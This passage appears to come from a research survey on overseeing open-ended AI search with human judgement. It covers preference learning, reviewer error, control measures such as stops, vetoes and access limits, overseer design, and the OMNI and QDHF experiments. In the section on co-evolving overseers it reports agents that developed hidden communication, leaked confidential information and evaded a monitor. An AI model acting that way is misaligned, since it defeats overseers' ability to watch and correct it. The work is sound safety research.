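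Such feedback would also have to cover safety, because judgments about which task is more interesting do not show which is safer. A dangerous task may be very interesting, so a search that followed its model of interestingness perfectly could still select dangerous tasks. Reviewers would have to judge safety separately, either with a second model or by excluding some tasks altogether. Preference-based training has the same problem when raters judge only how helpful an answer is, which is a reason to treat the two procedures alike.

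### When selection and training coincide

Selection can amount to preference-based training even without a preference model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop familiar from image generators such as Midjourney. The generator offers a user K pictures, the user picks one, and developers train the next generator on the chosen pictures. Ferbach and colleagues assume that users choose according to an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking picture x is proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is the picture's reward.

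As K becomes very large, the share of each picture in the generator's output changes by a simple rule:

p_(t+1)(x) = p_t(x) · e^(r(x)) / (the average of e^r over the current output)

After t rounds, the share is therefore proportional to p_0(x) · e^(t·r(x)). This is the solution from preference-based training, with the original generator as the reference model and β = 1/t. Each round of selection weakens the penalty for moving away from the original generator. A preferred style with a one-point advantage that starts at 1% of the output makes up 60% after five rounds and 99.6% after ten. Selection from fewer pictures is slower, because a picture's share can grow at most K-fold per round.

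This is good evidence that steering by selection and preference-based training are the same kind of process. People keep what they like, and the generator keeps getting better at pleasing them, even though nobody involved calculates a reward or tries to maximise one.

The output also loses its variety. Ferbach and colleagues prove that it eventually concentrates on the highest-rated pictures that the original generator could produce, whereas an open-ended search should keep producing new things. They assume that people's preferences stay fixed, and their model has no reward for novelty and no mutation that could create a picture outside the original range. The proof therefore covers the selection step of an open-ended search but not the steps that keep it producing new things.

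The reference model does not always distinguish preference-based training from selection, because developers can change it during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reference is usually static but can also be an earlier version of the system in training. If developers reset it to the current model after every round and keep β at 1, t rounds give the formula that Ferbach and colleagues derived for selection. The penalty in each round then applies only to that round's change, not to the total distance from the original model. The same reasoning weakens the proposal by Sheth and colleagues to limit how much each artifact differs from the last, because a search can still go anywhere if it takes enough small steps.

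### What novelty and the archive change

Preference-based training penalizes distance from the familiar, while open-ended search rewards it. The two distances aren't identical, since KL compares probability distributions and N compares one artifact with an archive. A preference model learns from comparisons of existing artifacts, so a novelty bonus sends the search towards the artifacts for which the model has the least training data.

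Selection makes the preference model's errors worse. Suppose a search scores 512 candidates, as many as POET could generate in one round, and all are equally good. If the model makes random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about three points too high, because the winner is the candidate with the largest positive error. If the candidates are so unfamiliar that the errors are twice as large, the score will be about six points too high.

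The novelty measure is also a stand-in, and a search can exploit it by producing many variations that differ only superficially. Zhang and colleagues found that a measure based on the wording of tasks could overrate the novelty of a task that combined two things the agent could already do. They therefore prefer a language model, which has learned enough about the world to recognise trivial variations. That training may also help it judge unfamiliar artifacts better than a small network fitted to 700 comparisons. So errors won't necessarily grow quickly with novelty, but researchers would need to measure this.

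The obvious remedy is to collect fresh comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used two techniques for this, and the first suits open-ended search better than the second. They fitted three preference models to different random samples of the data and showed people the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. An open-ended search could use the same method to choose artifacts for review. However, the method was crude, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random. Models fitted to the same kind of data can also all make the same wrong prediction. The second technique was to ask fewer questions as training went on, so that after twice as many steps, people answered about half as many questions per unit of time. That makes sense if the agent's behaviour settles down, but a search that keeps producing new kinds of artifacts would need people to keep answering at the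 original rate or faster.

The archive makes mistakes in the preference model harder to correct. Preference-based training updates a single system, so once people correct the preference model, further training can remove the behaviour that the old model rewarded. In an open-ended search, the correction only affects which candidates enter the archive from then on. Artifacts that the old model approved stay there, and the search continues to build on them. Removing one of them doesn't remove its descendants. To undo the mistake, reviewers would have to score the whole archive again and know which artifacts descend from which.

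An archive also has the advantage that a mistaken selection may affect only one line of descent, and if the program records the ancestry, people can restart from the point before the mistake. Mistakenly rejecting a stepping stone may be harder to notice because nobody sees what it would have led to. OMNI reduces this risk by leaving boring tasks a small chance of selection.

Preference judgements can also reward stepping stones. In Enduro, raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, and agents trained on their choices outperformed agents trained on the game's own score. But the raters knew the aim of the game and could see which behaviour led towards it. In a search without a known goal, they would have to guess which behaviours were stepping stones.

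### When the judges change as well

All the formulas so far treat r as fixed, but people's tastes respond to what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the subject they were writing about. The paper extends the analysis of selection by letting users' preferences move a little in each round towards the average of the generator's current output.

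If developers train only on what users pick, the system can settle into a state where the generator produces a single item and users have come to want exactly that item. Such a state exists for every item, and the system will reach it if the item has a large enough early advantage. Wei and colleagues prove this for starting points where the item already dominates the output and users' preferences are already close to it, so the theorem doesn't show that a slight early lead is enough.

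If a large enough share of the data at every round comes from a fixed reference set, the system ends in the same state wherever it starts. This stability limits open-ended search, because part of every generation has to come from the same data. Wei and colleagues confirmed their results in experiments with image generators and with GPT-2, an early language model.

In human steering, reviewers' judgment is partly meant to change, since they should be learning from the artifacts. But reviewers may approve more than before either because they have learned or because they have merely got used to what they see. Developers could tell the difference by regularly giving reviewers test cases with known answers. These would serve the same purpose for reviewers as reference data does for the generator, but they can only cover problems that somebody has already solved.

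A fixed reference also offers limited protection against malicious selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this by letting an attacker manipulate which images a generator trained on. Real images moved the output back towards normal, but a limited number of them did not defend against the attack. Artifacts that mislead reviewers could have much the same effect, since in both cases the wrong items pass selection.

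### How many judges would be enough?

Errors in human judgement matter less if developers can average them out. Suppose reviewers vote on whether an artifact is good or bad, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. A majority of n reviewers, with n odd, is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k reviewers from n. For three reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, this gives 72.9% for a unanimous correct verdict plus 24.3% for a correct verdict by two to one, or 97.2% in total.

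| Each reviewer is right | Votes needed for a majority that is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 75% | 9 |
| 55% | about 270 |
| 45% | No number is enough: 3 votes are right 43% of the time, 270 about 5% |

The human time required rises steeply near the evaluation limit. At the pace of Christiano's contractors, three votes on each of 512 candidates would take about 1.3 to 2.1 hours, and 270 votes on each would take 115 to 192 hours. An agent or a proof would take far longer to assess than the short video clips those contractors judged.

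When reviewers are right less than 50% of the time, extra votes make the verdict worse. This can happen when an artifact looks better than it is, and a search that keeps whatever reviewers approve will tend to collect such artifacts. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 candidates, 90 are good, 900 are plainly bad and 10 are bad but convincing. Reviewers judge the good and the plainly bad ones correctly 90% of the time, but recognize the convincing ones as bad only 10% of the time. A single reviewer would approve about 180 candidates, 55% of them bad. Nine reviewers voting by majority would approve about 101, 11% of them bad. Voting removes most of the bad artifacts, but nearly all of those that remain are convincing ones, which make up about a tenth of what the search will build on.

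Voting also assumes that reviewers make errors independently, but people who share training, instructions or a blind spot don't. If all reviewers are wrong about the same 10% of artifacts, a vote among 270 of them is right 90% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Training can greatly enlarge a small shared error. Suppose 55% of reviewers prefer a misleading artifact to an honest one. Adding more reviewers with the same bias would not remove the error, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes would score the misleading artifact about 0.2 points higher. If both artifacts were equally common at first, training with β = 0.1 would make the misleading one more than seven times as likely as the honest one. By the formula of Ferbach and colleagues, 30 rounds of selection would make it about 400 times as likely.

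Reviewers who are right 95% of the time are still likely to make mistakes over a long search. If they judged each of an artifact's 14 ancestors, the chance that they were right every time is just under half. Some errors may be harmless, and later reviews may catch others. But a search that runs for hundreds of generations needs reviews that can find old errors as well as judge new candidates.

### Human actions that aren't preferences

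People can also stop a run, veto an action, change the incentives or environments, audit the results and restrict access to the outside world. These actions depend on human judgement to very different degrees.

| Action | What someone has to judge | Possible without understanding the artifacts? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a run at a preset limit | Nothing during the run | Yes |
| Stop a run after a warning | Whether the signs are dangerous | Only if the signs are reliable |
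| Veto an action | The action and its likely effects | Sometimes |
| Change incentives or environments | How the search will respond | Sometimes, but with uncertain results |
| Audit | A sample of artifacts, or the reviewers and models that selected them | Only where a trusted test exists |
| Restrict real-world access | Whether the barrier holds | Yes, until someone uses the artifacts |

Stopping a system can be treated as expressing a preference. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models the off switch as a choice between two futures, in which the robot either carries on or stays where it is. The probability that a person presses the switch then follows the same exponential formula as the probability that they prefer one of two clips, so a program can learn what the person values from their use of the switch. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues,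 2026) describes a similar practice in robot learning, in which people take over when a robot makes a mistake and the program uses these interventions as training data.

A stop reveals something about a person's preferences, but it also ends the run, whether or not any model learns from it. A comparison has no effect until a program has fitted a model to it and used that model to train a system, and by then the damage may be done. A stop at a preset amount of computation is especially robust because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. It would have helped the sleeping scientist in Clune's example, provided the limit came before the dangerous point. People still have to judge where to set the limit, but they do so for the whole search, before it starts.

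Vetoing one action can be much easier than judging a whole artifact. Someone who doesn't know how an agent works can still refuse to let it delete their emails. But if the agent proposes a change to a program that controls a power station, the reviewer needs to foresee the consequences. The veto must also come in time because, as Luo and colleagues point out, restoring an earlier version of a robot's software doesn't repair an object the robot has broken. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, warn against treating the presence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

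Changing the incentives requires knowing less about individual artifacts and more about how the search behaves. A designer who sees agents becoming aggressive can reward cooperation without examining each agent, but may not be able to predict what the reward will produce. Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate this difficulty from the problem of human judgement. Researchers would specify exactly what they want and train a controller to adjust the incentives until the search produces it. If the controller failed even with a perfect specification, better human feedback alone wouldn't solve the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest copying a search partway through and letting the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies soon diverged, designers would have little reason to expect the same intervention to work twice.

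Auditors do have to judge artifacts, but they can examine a sample and spend longer on each one. If 1% of a large archive is dangerous, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one dangerous artifact, though the auditor still has to recognise it. Auditors can also examine the selection process, for example by checking whether a preference model's scores rise while results on an independent test fall. In doing so, they look for over-optimisation directly instead of adding more preferences to the model.

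Access restrictions depend least on understanding the artifacts. A program without a network connection can't send an email, regardless of what it has learned. Zhu and Cai argue that a laboratory system limited to approved procedures, with interlocks that block unsafe steps, may deserve more trust than a seemingly less consequential agent with unrestricted access to networks and passwords. They recommend widening an agent's permissions only as evidence accumulates that people can detect its failures and recover from them. Someone still has to verify that the barrier works, which is harder when the agent is good at finding unexpected ways around it. But the barrier stays the same while the archive grows, so engineers can test it more thoroughly than reviewers can test a stream of new artifacts.

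### How far the comparison holds

Steering by selection resembles preference-based training because repeated choice optimises for whatever wins approval, whether people pick the artifacts themselves or a fitted model picks for them. Evidence about where preference-based training fails therefore applies to this part of human steering. The problem may be even worse than that evidence suggests, because a search with a novelty bonus moves away from what its judges know, while standard preference-based training penalises this.

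Limits on computation and access can remain effective after people have stopped understanding the artifacts. They contain a search but don't help anyone find the useful artifacts in it. To benefit from the search, people have to release some of its artifacts. Choosing which ones again requires human judgement, and the most advanced artifacts are both the most tempting to release and the hardest to judge.

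## Theory: what a human observer is guaranteed to understand

People can choose sensibly which artifacts to release only if they still understand them. The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues gives a weak guarantee of this. A system counts as open-ended for people only while they can learn from it, so every artifact they study has to help them predict later ones. However, the later ones may grow in difficulty faster than people learn.

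### Novelty and learnability

The definition starts from an observer who watches a sequence of artifacts and, after seeing the first t, predicts a later one, artifact T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the system.

The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ for which

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

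In words, for an observer who has stopped learning, some later artifact is always harder to predict. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, a longer history always improves the prediction. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate novelty and learnability with a television that shows random noise. An observer can learn that every picture is noise, but after that no picture is harder to predict than the last, so novelty fails. If someone keeps switching to a random new channel, the observer is surprised again, but learnability fails because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

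The loss covers only what the observer cares about. A student who reads a laboratory's papers, for example, will try to anticipate the methods and ignore the font. The observer has to choose the loss without knowing the system, and may only watch. Hughes and colleagues call an observer whose feedback guides the system a proxy observer, and place it inside the system. By that logic, people who steer a search are part of it. If they favour artifacts they can already predict, the search may become easier for them to follow even though they understand no more than before.

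### Limited time and memory

Both conditions refer to an endless future, but no observer can watch forever. Hughes and colleagues therefore give each observer a time horizon, τ, and call a system finitely open-ended if the conditions hold for artifacts before τ. Their example is AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variations. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so its horizon is about a month.

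Memory also limits what an observer can learn. Someone who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles will keep finding new material, and the earlier articles will help with the later ones, but eventually the reader will start to forget. A reader who no longer remembers what a derivative is will struggle with an article on the chain rule, even after reading all the preparatory articles. At that point a longer history doesn't necessarily improve the reader's predictions, so the articles are no longer learnable for that reader.

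People can postpone losing track by compressing what they know into theories and sharing it, which is how technology has remained open-ended for humanity as a whole. But they don't all lose track at the same time. An average player stops being able to learn from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, while an expert still can. Anyone who claims that people can follow a system should therefore specify which people. A developer's own specialists may still follow a search long after outside auditors have lost track of it.

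### When people lose track

A system stops being open-ended for people when they can no longer follow it, but neither inequality makes it slow down, explain itself or stop. A superhuman AI might still judge itself to be open-ended at that point, so Hughes and colleagues put human observers first for safety. But they also suggest using language models to judge novelty and learnability. If developers replaced the human observer with a model, the system could keep passing the test after people could no longer follow it.

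To turn the definition into a safeguard, developers would have to add a rule, such as pausing the search when people stop getting better at predicting the artifacts it produces. They could apply such a rule because researchers can test how well people predict artifacts they haven't seen. But the rule would miss cases where people keep improving and still fall behind.

### How the gap can grow

An invented loss function, which doesn't come from any of the papers, shows how this can happen:

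ℓ(t, T) = T + 2^(−t)

The system is novel because, for a fixed t, the loss rises by one point with each later artifact, and it is learnable because, for a fixed T, each additional artifact studied halves the second term, which lowers the loss. Yet the loss on the next artifact, ℓ(t, t + 1), rises from 2.5 at t = 1 to about 11 at t = 10. Studying more artifacts after the first lowers the loss on any later artifact by less than half a point in total.

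If the loss is in bits, a loss of 2.5 corresponds to the observer giving the artifact that appears a probability of about 1 in 6, and a loss of 11 to about 1 in 2,000. The observer meets the definition's requirements throughout, but by the end can barely predict the next artifact.

A stronger condition would put a ceiling, c, on the loss for the next artifact:

E[ℓ(t, t + 1)] ≤ c for every t

This is compatible with open-endedness. Under the loss ℓ(t, T) = T − t, another invented example, the artifacts are novel and learnable, and the next artifact always has a loss of 1. The table compares an observer who keeps learning with one who stopped after the first artifact.

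| Artifacts so far | Loss on the next artifact, no ceiling: keeps learning | No ceiling: stopped | With ceiling: keeps learning | With ceiling: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.03 | 6.5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 1 | 10 |

Without a ceiling, it hardly matters whether the observer keeps learning. With one, an observer who keeps learning stays level with the system.

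The main drawback is that the search can go no faster than people learn. If the observer were a student who knew only Newton's laws, for example, the search would have to hold back quantum mechanics or reach it through intermediate results that the student could follow. Someone would also have to repeatedly predict artifacts before seeing them so that the loss could be measured.

Hughes and colleagues instead consider relaxing learnability, so that a longer history only has to help with high probability. This is more realistic, because one confusing artifact would no longer disqualify a system, but it does not stop the gap from growing.

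Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, strengthen the definition in another way, objecting that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They study bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward, as a gambler does with slot machines. For each level of reward, they calculate the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn it on average. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep improving its reward so that this minimum grows in proportion to time.

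Their condition concerns what the agent learns and doesn't require people to learn anything. But one of their examples suggests that pacing a search may help it as well as restrain it. In it, an agent faces an endless row of switches, most of which lower its reward. An agent that tries to use the whole row at once does disastrously, and one that sticks to a fixed number of switches eventually stops improving. An agent that gradually widens its range can keep improving. A ceiling would pace the search similarly, but at the speed of the human observer, who may learn far more slowly than the agent.

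### Predicting an artifact and judging its harm

Even a low ceiling wouldn't make artifacts safe, because a reviewer may correctly predict that the next program will delete a user's emails. A reviewer may also be baffled by a harmless picture.

People can also learn a lot from a system and still miss its most important flaw. In Go, researchers used adversarial search to find strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Someone who had studied each version of the program might never have seen the weakness. Hughes and colleagues cite this result to show that an open-ended system need not explore every part of a problem.

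Sheth and colleagues therefore add a separate measure of harm, h. The observer's knowledge after t artifacts is M_t, and the estimated risk of a future artifact A is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

An artifact is acceptable if its risk is no higher than a threshold, ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* for which

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε

One artifact passes and a later one doesn't. For example, a search for scientific discoveries might produce a harmless result and later produce one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

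Sheth and colleagues give a parallel formula for alignment with human values, and acknowledge that it is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone". The formula for harm isn't derivable from them either, since a search could produce ever stranger pictures that harm no one. Novelty makes certification harder to trust, but it doesn't prove that the search will produce a dangerous artifact.

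The formula also leaves out the worst case, in which the observer estimates a risk below ε and the actual harm is far above it. Both risks in the formula are estimates by the same observer at the same time, so the observer already expects the later artifact to be too dangerous and could stop the search. People are more likely to underestimate the harm if they can't predict what the artifact will be.

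A threshold for each artifact doesn't limit the total risk either. If every approved artifact has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 approvals bring the chance of at least one to 63%. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, examines what it would take to keep the total bounded over an endless series of changes. He assumes that safe and unsafe changes look partly alike to whatever decides which to accept. A stricter gate then rejects more safe changes along with the unsafe ones:

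share of safe changes accepted ≤ C · (share of unsafe changes accepted)^β

where C is a constant and β lies between 0 and 1. If the permitted risk shrinks quickly enough with each step, the expected number of safe changes accepted stays finite, and the system eventually stops improving. In one worked example with a million steps and a total risk budget of 1, the best possible classifier accepts about 87 useful changes. A gate that accepts a change only with a mathematical proof of safety accepts about 500,000.

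The result comes from a single-author preprint about yes-or-no decisions on changes to a model's parameters, so it applies only by analogy to people reviewing other artifacts. Scrivens also notes that the strict impossibility doesn't cover some risk limits that shrink very slowly, although the ceiling for a finite number of steps still applies to them. Proof does better in the comparison, but it requires someone to define safety mathematically. On GPT-2, his method gave an unconditional guarantee only for changes to at most 17,408 parameters.

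### Complexity budgets

Sheth and colleagues propose limiting the change between artifacts with a complexity or novelty budget. Whether this keeps people informed depends on what the budget measures. In the growing-gap example, each artifact is one point harder than the one before. A budget of one point per step would allow all of them, and the hundredth artifact would have a loss of about 100. To prevent this, the budget has to limit the loss for an observer who has studied everything so far, which is the same requirement as the ceiling.

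The alternative definition by Hughes and colleagues provides a possible unit, because it replaces the loss with the number of bits an observer needs to describe an artifact, given the earlier ones. A system is novel if this number keeps rising for an observer who has stopped learning, and learnable if it falls as the observer sees more artifacts. Developers could estimate this number with a compression program that has access only to what reviewers have read, and send back any artifact that needs too many bits.

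However, a change with a short description can still be dangerous. Replacing "deny" with "allow" in a program's access settings takes hardly any bits. A budget can limit how much reviewers have to take in, but it needs a separate check for harm. It also needs people who actually do the reading, because the compression program retains artifacts that they have forgotten.

### Overseers that develop alongside the system

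Sheth and colleagues want to develop overseers alongside the search. The novelty condition is a good reason to do so, because an overseer that stops learning will fall behind, although one that keeps learning can also change for the worse.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi et al., 2026) describes two ways this could happen. If developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, they may reinforce its blind spots. If an attacker and a defender train against each other, they may specialise against each other and leave other attacks untested. The survey also cites an experiment in which agents developed hidden ways to communicate through repeated feedback on their tasks. The agents leaked confidential information even though their instructions forbade it and a monitor read their messages.

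To detect such a decline, Gong and colleagues recommend measuring each change to the system with a fixed reference evaluator, J*, in a fixed environment, E*:

change in risk = r(S_(t+1); J*, E*) − r(S_t; J*, E*)

Here r is the measured risk and S_t is the system at round t. Without a fixed reference, a falling risk score could mean that the system has become safer or that the evaluator has become more lenient. But a fixed reference is an observer that has stopped learning, so if the system is novel for it, some later artifact will always be harder for it to predict. Developers therefore need one overseer that stays the same for comparison and another that keeps learning. Gong and colleagues suggest connecting the two by having old and new versions of an evaluator score the same candidates, but they regard evaluation under changing judges as an open problem.

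*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) presents a working version of this compromise. Its program divides the search into periods and freezes one evaluator for each. Meanwhile, challengers develop and take a test with known answers. At the end of a period, a challenger replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on a set criterion, and the program then discards the scores that depended on the old evaluator. In one experiment, this raised a review panel's acceptance rate for AI-written work from 21.8% to 40.5%.

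Acceptance measures reviewers' approval, so the increase would be reassuring only if the reviewers were reliable. The known answers, like test cases for human reviewers, cover only problems that someone has already solved.

Scrivens adds that adapting a gate does not by itself overcome his limit, because it only changes the balance between strictness and usefulness. A developing overseer would have to gain new insight into the artifacts and so get better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. His extended theorem still applies if the overseer's ability to tell them apart has an upper bound.

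### Do speed, novelty and safety conflict?

Sheth and colleagues claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. They also make the weaker claim that nobody can maximise all three at once. The first claim is too strong, because all three can improve as long as the current design is wasteful. For example, if engineers make a safety test ten times faster, they can run it twice on each artifact and still speed up the search, with room for more unusual candidates.

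The weaker claim is more plausible if people have to review everything:

artifacts per week × hours of review per artifact ≤ hours available

In 40 hours, reviewers can check 40 artifacts that take one hour each. If the artifacts become less familiar and take four hours each, they can check only 10. If the search still produces 40, reviewers must skip most of them or check them less thoroughly. More reviewers or better tests raise the limit, but if the time per artifact keeps growing, any fixed number of reviewers will eventually have to slow the search down. This trade-off comes from limited review capacity, and its severity depends on how quickly review becomes harder.

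Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, have a more formal argument for a different three-way conflict. They claim that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-improvement, complete isolation from people and unchanging safety. In their model, agents train only on data that they produce themselves. The information their state contains about the human safety standard, π*, can then never increase:

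I(π*; Θ_(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

where Θ_t is the state of all the agents at round t. Safe behaviour can also disappear if it happens not to occur in a round's training data, because nothing then reinforces it.

The inequality alone doesn't prove that safety declines, because the two sides can be equal. Agents that kept an unchanged copy of their original safety rules would lose no information about them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore treats the result as "a design constraint rather than a universal empirical law".

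Human steering breaks the isolation the argument depends on, because every informed human judgement brings in outside information. Wang and colleagues therefore give a reason to keep people involved, but their inequality doesn't show how much involvement is enough. The survey proposes testing whether safety drifts when nobody is attacking the system, by applying the same safety tests throughout and recording the candidates the search rejects as well as those it keeps. Researchers could repeat the test with different amounts of human review to see how much is needed to prevent drift.

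## Experiments: guiding open-ended search with human judgement

Researchers have so far tested whether human judgement, or a model of it, helps an open-ended search find more of what people want, and it usually does. Their main comparisons don't test whether it also makes the results safer. To answer the harder question of how much human review keeps a search safe, they would have to run the same search with different amounts of review.

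The experiments predate 2025 and used language models, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, that are now several generations old. A current model would probably be better at predicting what people find interesting. The experimental designs are still more informative than the scores, because they show who or what did the judging and what the researchers counted as success.

### Choosing by hand

Secretan, Stanley and colleagues presented Picbreeder, a public website where people guide the evolution of pictures, in 2008. Visitors saw a screen of pictures, each drawn by a small neural network, and clicked on the ones they liked. The program then mutated and combined the networks behind those pictures to make the next screen. People produced pictures of faces and insects this way, but Picbreeder was not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't show how much their choices sped up the search.

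In 2014, Woolley and Stanley ran a controlled comparison of human-guided novelty search and fully automatic methods, including novelty search on its own. Simulated agents had to solve a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into dead ends. A user picked interesting behaviours and could then use novelty search to fill the next generation with unusual descendants of them. The combination found solutions faster than the automatic methods did, and its solutions were simpler.

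Both experiments depended on users who could understand an artifact at a glance and were willing to keep choosing. Few people would do that for a search with 100,000 candidates, so later researchers trained models to choose in their place.

### Learning what people see as different

Quality-diversity search, a relative of novelty search, sorts artifacts into a grid by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. Normally an engineer has to choose the characteristics, such as a robot's height and weight. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, proposed learning them from people instead. A judge sees three artifacts and decides whether B or C is more similar to A. If the answer is B, the program adjusts its grid to reduce

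loss = max(0, m + D(A, B) − D(A, C))

where D is the distance between two artifacts on the grid and m is a margin. With a margin of 1, if B is at distance 2 from A and C is at distance 2.5, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero when C is at least one unit further from A than B is.

The judgements therefore affect how the search measures novelty, but it still scores quality with a fixed formula. Preference-based training, by contrast, learns how to score quality from human preferences.

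The first two experiments used simulated human judgements. In one, a robot arm with ten joints had to reach as many points as possible while keeping its joint angles even. In the other, a small robot explored a maze. The program computed the judgements from the true positions of the arm or robot, so Ding and colleagues could compare the learned grid with a perfect one. The arm search used 1,000 judgements for 100,000 candidates, and the maze search used 200 judgements for 200,000.

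The scores below combine the quality of the solutions with how much of the true grid they cover.

| How the search measured difference | Arm: everything found | Arm: final archive | Maze: everything found | Maze: final archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best automatic method in each column | 53.0 | 18.3 | 40.0 | 22.9 |
| Answers collected once, at the start | 54.5 | 31.8 | 35.6 | 23.7 |
| Answers collected in four rounds | 72.5 | 56.4 | 42.0 | 22.5 |
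| True positions | 74.8 | 74.8 | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows whether refreshing the learned model during the search helps. Both searches used the same number of answers, but one spread them over four rounds and drew the later questions from its growing archive. For the arm, refreshing closed most of the gap to a perfect measure. In the maze, refreshing helped the search find more solutions but not keep them. It found nearly as much as a search that knew the true positions, but its final archive scored only about half as well. This matters for steering because an open-ended search builds on the solutions it keeps.

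The four rounds came at the start and after 10%, 25% and 50% of the run. Ding and colleagues expected the learned measure to become more reliable, so they asked for human judgements less often as the run progressed, as Christiano and colleagues had done. That schedule suits a search with a planned end better than an open-ended one.

Ding and colleagues also tested the effect of judges' mistakes by reversing a share of the answers in the arm experiment. Reversing 5% made no significant difference. Even with 20% reversed, the refreshed model did better than one trained once on perfect answers. Ding and colleagues describe the reversals as simulating both bias and error, but the program chose them at random, so this experiment doesn't show whether the method could withstand a bias that judges share.

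The third experiment used images from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. DreamSim, a similarity model trained on human judgements of 20,000 sets of three images, supplied 10,000 answers. People working at the speed of Christiano's contractors would have needed 8 to 14 hours to give that many. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, measured quality.

For each of 100 prompts, 50 paid online workers compared a set of finished images from the search with a set of Stable Diffusion's highest-scoring random images, without knowing which was which. They preferred the search's images 58.4% of the time and the random ones 31.9% of the time, and could not decide in the remaining cases. They found the search's images more diverse 66.7% of the time, against 24.8% for the random ones. When a prompt combined two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, they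 judged the search's images more accurate 52.8% of the time, against 40.6%.

This user study is good evidence that a learned model of human judgement can make results more useful to people, since the raters were independent of the model that guided the search. *Diversity from Human Feedback*, also from 2023, supports the same conclusion with a similar method. It reports that characteristics learned from feedback matched what people wanted much better than those learned from the data alone.

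### One OMNI run, step by step

The clearest test of OMNI, the system by Zhang and colleagues in which a language model judges interest, took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which an agent collects materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues chose 15 tasks from the game as interesting, such as making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which were repetitions such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent would always fail. The program then repeated five steps:

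1. **Test the agent on the tasks.** The program corrects each success rate for luck by comparing it with the rate of an agent that acts at random. If random actions succeed 20% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 50%.
2. **Measure progress.** The program compares a recent average of the success rate with a slower one, after stretching the low end of the scale. A rise from 10% to 20% adds 0.19 to the measure, whereas a rise from 80% to 90% adds only 0.015. A fall also counts, so the agent practises tasks that it is starting to forget.
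3. **Ask what is interesting.** The program takes the task the agent does best, for example collecting wood, and labels it interesting. It tells GPT-3 that the agent can do this task and asks which of the others are interesting. GPT-3 might label collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring. The program then adds the best remaining task, such as placing a table, and asks again until every task has a label.
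4. **Combine the two.** Interesting tasks keep their full weight, and boring ones keep a thousandth of it.
5. **Train.** The program draws tasks according to these weights, and the agent attempts them and earns a point for each success. After a set number of training updates, the program returns to the first step.

If the agent were making equal progress on all 15 interesting and all 90 boring tasks, and the impossible ones received no training, selecting tasks by progress alone would devote 14% of training to interesting tasks. Adding the filter would raise that share to 99.4%.

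Before OMNI ran, the researchers guided GPT-3 with instructions and three worked examples. No human judged tasks during the run. GPT-3 received updated information about the agent's abilities, but the standard it applied for what is interesting did not change.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times for 100 million steps. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

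| How the program chose tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| By progress alone | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| By progress and interest (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI also did about as well as a version that used the researchers' own labels instead of GPT-3's. This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. The researchers had made the boring tasks by changing a number in the interesting ones, so GPT-3 only had to recognise repetitive tasks as boring. The test did not cover the harder problem in an open-ended search, which is choosing between two promising directions.

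In BabyAI, a simple world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, the agent learned 8 of 1,364 tasks with OMNI, 4 when the program chose tasks by progress alone, and 1 when it chose them at random. Most of the tasks were too hard for any of the methods.

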